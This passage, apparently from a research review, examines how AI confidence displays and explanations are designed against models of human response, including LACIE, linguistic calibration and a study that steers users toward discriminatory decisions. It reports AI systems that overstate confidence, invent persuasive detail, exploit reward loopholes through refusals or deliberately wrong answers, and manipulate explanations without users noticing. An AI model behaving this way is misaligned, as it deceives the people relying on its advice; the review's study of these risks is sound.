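Using averaged human answers as the AI may have affected the results. An average of people's answers tends to be wrong on questions that mislead people, while a trained model may also make mistakes that people would easily spot. The effect of exaggerating the confidence displayed with those mistakes is hard to predict from this experiment. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues tested the two-stage model of human behaviour, but not the fitted map, with a real image classifier that advised 37 dermatologists on whether to biopsy a skin lesion. The main patterns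 held, but the doctors changed their answers only about 30% of the time, and more experienced doctors did so less often.

People's responses also depended on how accurate they believed the AI was overall. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues described the same advice as 65%, 80% or 95% accurate. The displayed confidence had less effect on whether people used the advice when the stated accuracy was higher, and at 95% the effect was not statistically significant. A map fitted to people who expect 80% accuracy may therefore exaggerate confidence by the wrong amount for people who expect a different accuracy.

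The map may have worked better because participants got no feedback. They couldn't discover that answers shown with 90% confidence were right less than 90% of the time, and Li and Steyvers found that people who do get feedback learn to correct for an overconfident display. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that they treated each person's behaviour as fixed, and that altering the advice might change how people adapt to it.

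They also acknowledge that the advice was generally more accurate than the people receiving it, and stress that their methods are "not currently suitable for practical use". They agree that, by altering the confidence it displays, "the AI can mislead the user", and explain that they wanted to show why designers should model people, not to propose a product. Later in the paper they say, more hopefully, that the method could be deployed if the designer had an accurate enough model of human behaviour.

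In the Stanford HAI article, Zou answers the objection that an overconfident AI could talk people into mistakes. He argues that such mistakes are inevitable because a fallible person makes the final decision, and that a well-calibrated AI can't prevent them either if people ignore its vague advice. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a display that never causes errors, but it doesn't address how exaggeration changes which errors happen. If a person would have kept a right answer but gives it up because the screen showed 80% instead of 70%, the designer's choice caused that mistake.

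### Studies in which miscalibration did harm

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. People first answered alone, then saw an AI's suggestion with a statement that the system was highly, moderately or slightly confident, and could revise their answers. The researchers scripted the AI to be right on exactly ten of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 26% of the time, so this AI was also better than its users.

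Fregosi and colleagues counted a suggestion as calibrated if it was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and as miscalibrated if it was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Eight puzzles had calibrated suggestions, seven had miscalibrated ones, and the remaining five had suggestions with medium confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 points between people's first and final answers on the calibrated puzzles and by only 2 points on the miscalibrated ones.

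The researchers also measured automation bias, the tendency to accept wrong advice from a machine. When the advice was wrong, about 46 people gave up a right answer for every 100 who kept one on the miscalibrated puzzles, compared with about 14 on the calibrated puzzles. People also rejected correct advice when it was shown with low confidence. Among those who had started with a wrong answer, about six kept it for each person who switched.

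This contradicts the 2022 result less directly than it appears to from the numbers, mainly because "miscalibrated" means something different in each case. The fitted map raises every estimate but keeps them in order, so an answer displayed at 92% is still more likely to be right than one displayed at 80%. In the puzzles that Fregosi and colleagues call miscalibrated, the order is reversed, with high confidence on the wrong answers and low confidence on the right ones. Of the 15 puzzles with a high or low label, only eight had a high label on a right answer or a low label on a wrong one, so people could learn almost nothing from the label.

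Under their definition, whether a suggestion counts as calibrated also depends on how it turned out. A perfectly calibrated aid is wrong on one in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence, and those answers would count as miscalibrated.

The baselines also differ. The 2-point gain is relative to people's own first answers, while the gains in the 2022 study are relative to other people who saw the original confidence. Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so the calibrated and miscalibrated suggestions came with different puzzles, which may have differed in difficulty. Fregosi and colleagues mention this as a limitation.

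The finding about automation bias holds despite these differences, and it agrees with the activation network's prediction that confident, wrong advice moves people most. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that distorted confidence may be a useful nudge in simple settings but could harm decisions when the stakes are high or the problems are hard. Their experiment used puzzles, so it supports the claim about hard problems better than the claim about high stakes.

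*Understanding the Effects of Miscalibrated AI Confidence on User Trust* (2024) is a more direct challenge because it tests AI confidence that is simply too high or too low. Overconfidence led people to accept more wrong advice, underconfidence led them to reject more correct advice, and both worsened outcomes. Helping people judge the AI's confidence made them better at noticing the miscalibration but did not improve outcomes.

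So whether overconfidence helps depends on how much good advice people would otherwise have ignored, compared with how much bad advice they will now accept. That balance varies with the people, the task and the AI, which is a reason to fit the map to data from the setting where people will use it rather than borrow α and β from another experiment.

### Where the learning happened

All the learning in the 2022 study took place before anyone used the fitted map. The data for the human-response model cost around $600 to collect. Vodrahalli and colleagues used it to train two networks, with nearly 1,200 weights in total, to model how a person's age, schooling, opinion of AI and initial confidence affect their response to advice. Once α and β are fixed, the data and networks are no longer needed, and the deployed map's only input is the AI's estimate.

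Once the display map is frozen, the human-response model affects it only through the values of α and β, which also depend on the objective. Vodrahalli and colleagues note that the choice of loss function is arbitrary, and that a designer could use a different one where mistakes have very serious consequences. A designer could also replace the correct answer in the loss with the AI's own answer. The same procedure would then maximise people's agreement with the AI, whether or not it was right. When the AI's advice is usually right, both objectives favour a confident display, so someone who saw only the final α and β might be unable to tell which objective the designer had used.

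## Language models trained end to end against a simulated reader

Vodrahalli and colleagues' optimizer had only two numbers to adjust. In 2024, two research groups applied the same basic loop to whole language models, predicting how a reader would respond to a display and then changing the display to improve the result. A language model's text can convey confidence openly, through a percentage or a phrase such as "I'm fairly sure", or indirectly, through a brisk tone or a lot of detail. Training against a simulated reader can change all of these together, and differently for every question, so a model trained this way is a confidence-shaping policy.

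### LACIE: a speaker and a listener

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained a "speaker" model on the reactions of a "listener" model. To produce the training data they used Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters, in both roles:

1. The speaker writes ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Its instructions are to use one or two sentences and to reflect how confident it is and why.
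2. The researchers' software extracts the answer from each response and checks it against the answer key.
3. The software blanks out the answer and passes the rest to the listener, with instructions to pretend to know nothing about the world and to judge only the phrasing. The listener returns a probability of accepting the answer.
4. A probability above 0.66, the median in the training data, counts as acceptance.
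5. The software pairs up responses to the same question and marks the better one in each pair.

The blanking in step 3 was necessary because, without it, the listener accepted most of the answers it would have produced itself, however they were phrased.

Step 5 needs a ranking of the four possible outcomes:

| | Listener accepts | Listener rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | Best | Second worst |
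| Answer is wrong | Worst | Best (tied) |

Direct preference optimization then fine-tunes the model to make the better response in each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used 13,785 pairs.

The ranking is not numerical, but the points that the researchers later gave to human judges follow the same order: 1 for accepting a right answer or rejecting a wrong one, −0.5 for rejecting a right answer and −1 for accepting a wrong one. If an answer has a probability p of being right, it scores 2p − 1 points on average when the listener accepts it and 1 − 1.5p when the listener rejects it. The speaker therefore does better by sounding confident when p is above about 57%. Above that level, it has no incentive to make a 95% answer sound surer than a 70% one, because the points don't depend on how confident an accepted answer sounds.

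Training the speakers made the listener much better at telling right answers from wrong ones on new questions. Given a right and a wrong answer from the original Mistral-7B, the listener rated the right one as more acceptable 54% of the time, little better than chance. After LACIE training the figure was 74%, compared with 58% for a speaker trained only to prefer right answers. For the largest speaker, Llama3-70B, it rose from 53% to 80%. But the same listener had supplied the training data, so the speakers might have learned cues that work only on it.

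To test that possibility, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had five people recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk judge answers to 100 trivia questions. They told the judges that the answers came from a teammate in a game. The original Mistral-7B had answered half of the questions correctly. The researchers excluded every case where the judge already knew the answer, which left 79 answers from the original model and 78 from the trained one.

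| | Original model | After LACIE training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 10 | 24 |

People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones. Making the speaker sound less sure across the board would have been worse, because people would have accepted fewer right answers too. Some of the 24 rejections may have been of responses that gave no answer, which are easy to reject. The study is also small, with five judges and one of the smaller models.

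### Linguistic calibration: scoring the reader's forecast

In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, Band, Li and colleagues (2024) worked with whole paragraphs, which can contain many claims and have no single confidence, so they measured the reader's confidence instead. They call a model linguistically calibrated for a particular reader if the forecasts she makes after reading its text are calibrated.

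Band and colleagues trained their model, Llama 2 7B, in two stages. The first taught it to state how confident it is in its claims. The model wrote eight paragraphs on the same topic, and Anthropic's Claude 2 summarized them in one paragraph that stated how sure to be of each claim, based on how many of the eight contained it. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to write such summaries directly, using 10,000 topics.

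The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model generates texts and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. One topic in the test set is the classic book in which a boy hides in a ship's barrel of apples. The trained model's paragraph gives a 75% chance that this is *Treasure Island*, 15% that it is *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, 5% that it is *The Adventures of Tom Sawyer* and 5% that it is something else. A simulated reader then gets the question and forecasts the answer from the paragraph alone. The reward is the natural logarithm of the probability that the reader assigned to the correct answer. If the reader copies the percentages, the reward is ln 0.75, or −0.29, because the book is *Treasure Island*. The reward would have been −1.90 if the book had been *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*.

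Because running Claude 2 as the reader throughout this stage would have been expensive, Band and colleagues collected its forecasts on 20,000 questions and trained two smaller models to imitate them. One lists the possible answers in a paragraph, and the other gives each a probability.

For the human evaluation, people read paragraphs from three versions of Llama 2 7B on each of 1,008 questions and reported how likely the paragraph made its leading answer:

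| Version | Accuracy of leading answer | ECE of readers' forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Trained for factual accuracy, with no confidence statements | 59.6% | 0.404 |
| First stage only | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Both stages | 60.1% | 0.116 |

Most of the improvement comes from stating any confidence at all. Readers treated the accuracy-trained model's flat assertions as certain, so its ECE equals its error rate. Training against a reader accounts for the smaller drop in ECE, from 0.163 to 0.116, and the 95% confidence intervals for those two figures overlap slightly. With a simulated reader and more than 11,000 questions, the corresponding drop was from 0.166 to 0.108, and the intervals were far apart.

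The human readers were also unusually similar to the simulated one. Band and colleagues told them to interpret the paragraphs literally and ignore what they already knew. They tested 117 people, kept the best 15, and later dropped five whose judgements had stopped agreeing with Claude's. The evaluation shows that careful, literal readers can use the text, but it is weak evidence of how ordinary readers would respond.

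Without further training, the model was better calibrated than the accuracy-trained version in other fields, though its calibration error was often still large. With a simulated reader, expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.439 to 0.213 on science exam questions and from 0.620 to 0.342 on biomedical ones. The confidence of someone reading the biomedical paragraphs would still be off by 34 percentage points on average.

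### What the models learned to write

The most visible change in the LACIE speaker was that it often declined to answer. Mistral-7B declined fewer than 1% of questions before training and 25% afterwards, although its training data contained no refusals. The trained model was fairly good at choosing which questions to decline. The original model had answered 33% of these correctly, compared with 62% of the rest. The trained model's accuracy on the questions it answered hardly changed, but accuracy on all questions fell from 55% to 45%.

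A reward for calibration can also encourage a model to give wrong answers. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions and state their confidence, and rewarded some of them with the Brier score alone. That score penalizes even a well-calibrated 70% on average, but it gives no penalty for a wrong answer stated with 0% confidence. On easy mathematics questions, a model trained only on correctness was 95% accurate, while the one trained on the Brier score was less than 0.1% accurate.

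LACIE's ranking has a similar loophole, because a wrong answer that the listener rejects ranks as high as a right answer that it accepts. The training pairs contained only real attempts to answer, which may have limited the effect, but it is hard to say how many of the new refusals come from ignorance and how many from this incentive. When asked which number-one single came from a Diana Ross album, the original model correctly named "Upside Down", but the trained model replied that it wasn't familiar with her work.

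Band and colleagues avoid this loophole by basing the reward on the probability that the reader gives to the true answer. If the model gives a wrong answer and then says not to trust it, the reader still has to guess the true one, so the model scores poorly.

When the LACIE speaker answers, it tends to sound more confident if it is right. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues labelled 100 responses by hand without knowing which model had written each. The trained model hedged more on wrong answers and gave more detail with right ones. It also sometimes adopted an authoritative tone that the researchers thought people might find rude. For example, when asked in which month the attack on Pearl Harbor took place, it gave "Pearl Harbor. Duh." as its reason for answering December with 100% confidence.

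The added detail may be false, because language models often invent supporting detail. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues found that models without LACIE training added false memories, such as having seen a film in the cinema. LACIE checks only the extracted answer against the key, so a speaker that surrounds a right answer with invented detail gets full credit if the detail persuades the listener. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, training nevertheless raised the speaker's truthfulness score from 0.27 to 0.55, but lowered its informativeness score from 0.99 to 0.90.

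The linguistically calibrated model seldom refuses to answer, and instead hedges by dividing its probability among several answers. For example, it gives a 70% chance that the gene most often mutated in Tay-Sachs disease is HEXA, which is correct, and a 30% chance that it is another gene. It also makes less precise claims, which are easier to get right. When Band and colleagues had it write short biographies, 47% of its claims were accurate, compared with 40% for the accuracy-trained model, and they attribute such gains partly to this lower precision. Its paragraphs often end with a vague claim stated as certain, such as that generations of readers have loved a book.

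### How this differs from a display map

Anyone can plot a display map as a curve, but the policies in these studies are language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters that answer questions in free text. No one can tell from those parameters how sure a given answer will sound.

A reader who knows that a display doubles the log-odds can halve them to recover the original confidence, but she has no such formula when an answer expresses confidence through tone, as "Duh" does. At best, she could record how often answers in that tone turn out to be right.

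A display map also needs an estimate of the probability that an answer is right, but a trained language model can express confidence without one. LACIE never computes this probability. The speaker produces its answer and its tone together, and training strengthens the combinations that rank higher.

*Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a method closer to a display map. The method has the model answer each question ten times, measures how much the answers differ in meaning, and converts the result into one of five confidence levels. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to use a sentence that matches the level. An auditor could check each training sentence against the uncertainty measured for it.

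Band and colleagues' first stage works in much the same way, measuring confidence as the share of eight sampled paragraphs that contain the claim. In the second stage, training on the reward changes the wording, so a stated 75% is no longer guaranteed to match that share.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) finds signs that language models already have a weak internal signal of whether an answer is right, and that calibration training sharpens this signal and connects it to the confidence they state. Whether someone else could extract the signal and compare it with the stated confidence is a separate question.

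Like a fitted map, these policies need the listener and the simulated reader only in training. The finished model receives the question but no information about who is asking, so it has no basis for sounding surer to a sceptic than to a trusting reader.

### Accurate beliefs without literally true statements

Band and colleagues use a logarithmic reward, which is a proper scoring rule applied to the reader's forecast. The average score therefore falls when the model's output makes the reader more certain than the evidence supports. A reward based on the reader's approval would not include this penalty.

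The same rule rewards the model for being accurate as well as calibrated, and it favours only accurate beliefs. If there are two possible answers and the model can identify the right one with 90% confidence, and passes that confidence on, its average reward is −0.33, compared with −0.61 at 70% confidence.

But the text affects the reward only through what the reader comes to believe. The reader described earlier squeezes probabilities towards 50%, so she takes 90% as 79% and 97.5% as 90%. If the true chance is 90%, the average reward is −0.37 when the model writes "90%" and −0.33 when it writes "97.5%". Training against this reader would therefore teach the model to overstate its confidence, even though the scoring rule is proper and her belief ends up accurate.

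The conflict between stating confidence accurately and giving the reader an accurate belief hardly arose in Band and colleagues' experiment, because their simulated reader took percentages at face value and their instructions told the human readers to do the same. A literal reader forms an accurate belief only from an accurate statement. The two goals diverge as the simulated reader becomes more realistic, so a better model of human responses can't be counted on to make the approach more honest.

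The reward doesn't penalize other kinds of false statements either. A made-up anecdote that moves the reader from 60% to a well-founded 80% earns the same reward as a good argument that does the same. Each paragraph is also scored on only one question, so a false claim that has no bearing on that question doesn't lower the score.

Another family of methods avoids the problem by leaving the reader out. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) introduced a reward that gives one point for a correct answer and adds a Brier score for the model's stated confidence. A model that states confidence c receives 2c − c² when it is right and −c² when it is wrong. If the answer has probability p of being correct, the average reward is 2pc − c², which is highest when c equals p. That maximum is p², so the model also gains by being right more often, and deliberately wrong answers earn nothing. Tan and colleagues found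 that rewards with this property kept accuracy close to that of a model trained on correctness alone.

Such a reward makes the stated number literally true but doesn't account for how the reader interprets it. A reader who treats probabilities as closer to 50% than they are would still misread it. Unless the reader takes the number at face value, a designer therefore has to choose between making the number accurate and making the reader's resulting belief accurate.

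### When the simulated reader is wrong

A proper scoring rule rewards accuracy only in the beliefs it scores, which in training are those of a simulated reader. The optimizer can exploit any difference between this reader and real people. It searches for text that earns a high reward, and it will find text that the simulated reader misjudges as readily as text that informs. Past a certain point, further training can raise the simulated score while making the text worse for people, a problem called over-optimization.

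Band and colleagues' reader had this kind of flaw. It gives each possible answer a probability separately, so the total can exceed 100%. If a question has four plausible answers and the model has no idea which is right, honest text would lead the reader to give each answer 25%, for a reward of −1.39. Text that got the reader to give each answer 90% would earn −0.11, whichever was right, though a person would learn nothing from it. To prevent this, Band and colleagues subtract from the reward five times the difference between the total and 100%. Here the total would be 360%, and the penalty of 13 would outweigh the gain.

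That correction works because the researchers knew about the flaw. For unknown flaws they used a more general safeguard, a Kullback–Leibler or KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its starting point. The model's objective becomes

reward − β × ln(probability of the text under the trained model / probability of the text under the starting model)

with β = 0.1. A paragraph that has become 100 times as probable as it was at the start loses about 0.46. To make up for this, it has to raise the reader's probability for the right answer from, say, 50% to 79%. The reasoning behind the penalty is that the simulated reader learned from the starting model's text, so it is most likely to be reliable on text of that sort and least likely to be reliable on strange new phrasings.

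The penalty doesn't correct errors that the simulated reader makes on ordinary text. If the simulated reader gives more weight to an authoritative tone than real readers do, and the starting model already uses that tone fairly often, the trained model can use it more with little penalty. A stronger penalty would reduce this, but it would also hold back useful changes. As a further check, Band and colleagues saved the model at intervals, picked the five versions with the highest reward, and kept the one with the lowest ECE when Claude was the reader. This protects against the small reader's errors only where Claude doesn't share them.

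Language models make poor stand-ins for people unless researchers design the simulation carefully. *KnowledgeGain* (2026), a study of science news written to help readers learn, found that a language model asked to answer questions as a reader was far too accurate and never said it didn't know. A more carefully designed simulation came close to people's results after they had read a news article, but it still showed too much knowledge beforehand. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) compared simulated people with real ones in conversations meant to change their minds. On its measure of human likeness, ordinary language models scored 64, a human reference scored 80, and a simulation that explicitly tracked beliefs and updated them by the rules of probability scored 81.

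The simulated readers of 2024 were also unrealistic because they had no opinions of their own. LACIE's listener acts as if it knows nothing, and Band and colleagues' reader ignores what it already knows. In Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues' experiments, people's confidence in their own first answer had more effect on whether they used advice than the advice's confidence did. A policy trained with these simulated readers is therefore not trained on readers who already disagree with it.

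### Readers fitted to human decisions

The obvious remedy is to build the simulated reader from records of real people, as Vodrahalli and colleagues did for their map. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) did this for a language model. The reader had to decide whether a short social media post was written by a person or an AI. The model supplied two to six hints, each beginning "Look for", without giving a verdict.

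Shu and colleagues first collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw hints from several leading models. These hints were almost useless, and people were right 51.3% of the time. The researchers then trained a set of five small networks to predict how people would decide after seeing a post and its hints. The networks correctly predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on posts held back from training. They estimated that no predictor with the same inputs could have exceeded about 73%, because people given the same post and hints often disagreed.

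The reward was 1 plus the logarithm of the predicted probability that a person would decide correctly, with a floor at −5 to limit the effect of extreme predictions. It also included a KL penalty and a small charge for length. In the final test, 693 new participants made 7,455 decisions with hints from one of four trained models:

| Training of the hint-writing model | Estimated human accuracy |
|---|---|
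| Against a reader fitted to human decisions | 63.7% |
| Against a reader fitted to a language model's imitation of human decisions | 55.1% |
| On an AI judge's preferences between hints | 51.0% |

The fourth model, which had itself learned to detect AI text, also did worse than the one trained with the human-based reader. The top two rows give the most informative comparison because their methods differ only in whose decisions the simulated reader learned from. The language model that stood in for people was right 76.4% of the time on a task where real people's accuracy was close to chance. It probably needed little help from the hints, so its decisions carried little information about which hints help people.

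This is good evidence for fitting the simulated reader to people, but the hints also show how a policcan steer beliefs without stating any confidence. Shu and colleagues discuss an AI-written post whose author is "pumped but pretty nervous too" about a new job. A hint could point out the neatly balanced contrast of emotions, which suggests an AI author, or the informal, emotional language, which suggests a human one. Both hints would be accurate, so a model that has worked out the answer can convey it by choosing which one to give. Participants had hints with every post, so the experiment can't distinguish people who learned to recognize AI text from people who inferred the model's verdict from the hints.

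Designers can use the same method even if they don't care whether the reader's belief is accurate. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion*, train a persuader with rewards read from a simulated listener's internal state at each turn of the conversation.

Research on stated confidence has largely moved towards rewards that don't involve a simulated reader. Most of the methods that Tan and colleagues review score a model's stated confidence directly against whether its answer was correct. But *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) reports that when a model writes its confidence as text and learns from a single reward, it ends up using only a handful of distinct values. For someone reading the screen, this has the same effect as rounding.

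Shu and colleagues fitted their simulated reader to real human decisions but trained hints instead of confidence statements. LACIE and linguistic calibration trained confidence statements, but used language models as the readers. None of these studies trained a model's stated confidence against a reader fitted to human decisions. Doing so would most directly test whether the approach can correct the ways people misread confidence.

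## Choosing the display separately for each case

A language model trained against a simulated reader can treat any two questions differently, but a rule doesn't have to be learned to depend on the case as well as the estimate. Suppose an aid has an estimate of 70% for each of two photographs, one of a bridge and one of a street. A display map would show the same figure for both, but a designer could write a rule by hand that adds ten points whenever there is a bridge in the picture.

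### When one rule is enough

Feng and Tang work out what a designer can gain by choosing the display separately for each case. Their designer knows the true chance for every kind of case and must keep the ECE within a fixed limit. The person has no information except the displayed figure, takes it at face value, and does whatever would be best if it were true.

Here is an invented example. A drug manufacturer supplies an aid that displays the chance that a treatment will help. A doctor treats whenever the display shows 70% or more, and the manufacturer earns the same amount each time. Of 100 patients, 25 have each of four true chances:

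| True chance | Honest display | Manufacturer's best display with no calibration error | Manufacturer's best display with an ECE of 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 70% | 70% |
| 60% | 60% | 70% | 70% |
| 40% | 40% | 40% | 70% for two-thirds of them, 40% for the rest |
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Patients treated | 25 | 50 | About 67 |

The display in the third column is perfectly calibrated, because the patients shown at 70% have true chances of 80% and 60%, which average 70%. The manufacturer doubles its sales by merging these two groups, without calibration error. If 70% is the doctor's break-even point, the harm from treating the 60% patients cancels the benefit from treating the 80% patients, so the aid is worth nothing to her.

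With a budget of 5 points, the manufacturer can add two-thirds of the 40% patients, picked at random. Treatment then helps only 62.5% of the patients shown at 70%. The doctor is now worse off than if she had no aid and treated nobody. (A looser budget doesn't always hurt the person. Feng and Tang construct another example in which both sides gain from one.)

The manufacturer's payoff does not depend on which patient the doctor treats or whether the treatment works, so Feng and Tang's result about overstating high chances and understating low ones applies. Either kind of error may be absent, however. Apart from the calibrated merging, the display here understates no chances, because the manufacturer gains nothing from a very low figure. A designer paid for every quick decision might understate low chances too, if doctors decided quickly only when the display was close to 0% or 100%.

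A designer of this kind also does not need case-by-case rules. The designer can build a perfectly calibrated predictor, which may merge some cases, and then alter its figures by one common rule. Any display that fits the budget can be turned into such a predictor by replacing each displayed figure with the rate at which the event happens after it. A common rule can then turn these rates back into the original figures, in the original proportions. Some cases may get a different figure from before, but each figure appears as often as it did, so the designer does equally well.

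Unlike a display map, the common rule may be random, and so may the first step. In the example, the manufacturer randomly picks some of the 40% patients and merges them with the two groups above them. The merged group has a true rate of 62.5%, which the second step always displays as 70%. Without randomness, a rule based only on the estimate could get no more than 50 patients treated. Feng and Tang also give an example in which the second step has to be random, and they leave finding the best non-random display as an open problem.

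A curve of this shape is weak evidence of a designer's motives, because neural networks often make similar errors at both extremes. Feng and Tang suggest that their theorem may explain these errors if the training loss is treated as the designer's payoff, but they acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions may not fit every loss function. The explanation is still a conjecture because the usual losses depend on outcomes.

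### When the designer cares which case it is

A common rule can't produce every miscalibrated display. In Feng and Tang's example, two equally frequent kinds of case both have a true chance of 50%, but the display shows 12.5% for one kind and 87.5% for the other. A perfectly calibrated predictor has to give 50% to both kinds, so a common rule applied to its predictions has to treat them the same way. The rule could still show each figure at random half the time, and a designer who didn't care which cases got the high figure would earn just as much.

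The choice of rule would matter to the manufacturer if it made money on only some patients. Suppose that all 100 patients have a true chance of 60%, that the manufacturer profits only from the 50 whose insurers pay full price, and that the ECE budget is again 5 points. A common rule can raise the display to 70% for a random half of the patients, about 25 of whom will be profitable. A rule that uses the insurer's name can raise it for exactly the 50 profitable patients. The doctor treats the same number of people and the ECE is the same, but the manufacturer earns about twice as much.

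Choosing the display separately for each case doesn't require a system that learns from people. For the usual expected calibration error (ECE), Feng and Tang give an efficient algorithm that computes the designer's best display exactly, even when the payoff depends on the case. The algorithm needs the true chances, the payoffs and the person's decision rule. Its only model of how people respond is the assumption that they believe the confidence they are shown.

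The theorem also doesn't cover a designer who just wants the doctor to be right, because whether the doctor is right depends on the outcome. If the doctor has information of her own, this designer may have a good reason to consider more than the estimate. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez propose one way to do this, using the person's own confidence as an input.

### One behaviour model, two targets

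In *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin fitted a human-response model to real decisions and used it to choose the AI's explanation for each case. Each explanation is a list of scores for how much each feature of the case counts for or against the AI's recommendation.

They used four tasks: guessing whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year, predicting whether a defendant will reoffend, judging whether a text is biased, and judging whether a text is toxic. They first collected decisions from 272 people, who each judged 15 cases with an AI's recommendation and explanation. For each task they trained a small neural network to predict the person's decision, and the networks correctly predicted between 65% and 79% of the decisions held back from training.

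Li and Yin then froze the networks and generated a new explanation for every case. Their procedure starts with random scores and adjusts them until the network predicts that a person will probably make the target decision. The AI's recommendation stays the same, and a penalty keeps the scores adding up in its favour. Nothing else connects the scores to how the AI reached its recommendation, and the procedure doesn't need access to the AI.

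They ran the procedure with two targets. The benign target was the decision reached by statistically combining people's unaided judgements with the AI's recommendation, and it was generally more accurate than either alone. The adversarial target depended on group membership, for example "will reoffend" for every black defendant and "will not reoffend" for every white one.

| Task | People who saw ordinary explanations | People who saw the benign version | People who saw the adversarial version | Accuracy with the benign version | Fairness with the adversarial version |
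|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 151 | 77 | 82 | Higher | Worse (false positives) |
| Reoffending | 160 | 84 | 92 | Higher | Worse (false positives) |
| Biased text | 119 | 69 | 71 | Higher | Worse (false negatives) |
| Toxic text | 173 | 46 | 65 | No clear change | Borderline (false positives) |

People who saw ordinary explanations of the toxic texts were already right more than 80% of the time, which left little room for improvement. The evidence on fairness is less consistent than the evidence on accuracy. Li and Yin compared the groups' false positive and false negative rates in each task, and only three of the eight comparisons were significant at the 5% level.

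Li and Yin used the same networks for the helpful and harmful versions. They changed the target decision but kept the same search procedure and settings. A company that collected behavioural data to help its users would therefore already have what it needed to steer them, as would anyone else who obtained the data. Li and Yin conclude that such data need protection.

Li and Yin also conclude that people generally didn't notice anything wrong. Participants rated the explanations for qualities such as usefulness, transparency and agreement with their own reasoning, and they gave the altered explanations about the same ratings as ordinary ones, whichever target the alterations served. This evidence is indirect, because Li and Yin didn't report asking anyone whether an explanation looked odd. Each participant also saw only one kind of explanation and so couldn't compare the two, though real users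 couldn't either.

A display map couldn't be optimized directly for the adversarial target, because it would have to show the same confidence for a black defendant and a white defendant with the same estimate. A case-dependent confidence display could show different confidences for the two, but it would probably have less effect than an explanation, since it has only one number to adjust and the explanations in the reoffending task had eight.

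### Whether to show anything at all

An aid can also choose whether to display its estimate or leave the person to decide without it. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, worked out when an aid should always show its estimate. Let V(x) be the probability that a person decides correctly after seeing a calibrated estimate x. If the display affects her accuracy only through x, and V is convex, then showing every estimate in full is the best calibrated display. This is because merging two estimates replaces them with their average, and when V is convex, people are no more accurate with that average than they are, on average, with the two separate estimates.

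In the experiment, people judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, with help from the language model GPT-4o. In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, and V was roughly convex. They were correct about 73% of the time after seeing an estimate of 24%, 79% after seeing 81%, and only 62% after seeing 50%. If an aid merged equal numbers of statements at 24% and 81% and displayed about 52% for all, accuracy would fall from 76% to about 63%.

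People gave the estimates too little weight. When the AI's estimate was above 69% or below 33%, they would have done better to copy it. Agarwal and colleagues therefore predicted that the best policy would let the AI decide those statements alone and show people the estimate for the rest. They tested this and four other policies on 2,000 new people:

| Policy | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People decide everything and see no estimates | 68.9% |
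| People decide everything and see every estimate | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three figures | 72.5% |
| AI decides the confident cases; people see no estimates for the rest | 74.7% |
| AI decides the confident cases; people see the estimates for the rest | 74.9% |

All five policies depend only on the AI's estimate, and a more tailored policy could have gained little. A statistical classifier that used both the AI's estimate and the person's own judgement reached 75.3%. Designing separate policies for more and less skilled, diligent or overconfident people would have raised predicted accuracy by at most half a point. When Agarwal and colleagues repeated the calculation with the newer model GPT-5.6 Sol, the best combination of human and AI was negligibly better than leaving every decision to the AI.

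The case for full disclosure also depends on the designer's aim. If the designer wanted people to agree with the AI rather than decide correctly, the best display for the same participants would have only two values.

It also assumes that only the displayed estimate matters. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that this assumption typically fails when the person and the AI draw on overlapping information, and Agarwal and colleagues agree. In their experiment, people who saw no estimates did 1.6 points better than the first stage had predicted, probably because statements that GPT-4o was sure about were also easier for people. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) allows for overlap and for people who misjudge it. It recommends withholding advice from a weak AI, showing advice from a moderately good one, and automating the task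 once the AI is strong enough.

Selective disclosure applies a similar idea to individual cases. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I Stay or Should I Show?*, trained a policy to predict where advice would help. They used cases that some people had judged with advice and others without it. From the features of a case, the policy estimates the probability of a mistake under each condition:

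value of showing the advice = P(mistake without advice) − P(mistake with advice)

If there is a limit on how often the aid can show advice, the best policy shows advice where this value is highest, and never where it is negative. The estimates describe an average person, so the policy adapts to the case but not to the user.

Giacchetta and colleagues tried this on emails that might be fraudulent, where the advice was a program's verdict, and on blurry images, where it was a list of likely categories. In existing records of people's decisions, advice lowered accuracy on the emails from 79% to 76%. When the policy could show advice on about 30% of the emails, accuracy rose to 81%. On the images, accuracy was 77% without advice, 85% when everyone saw it, and 86% under the policy at its best.

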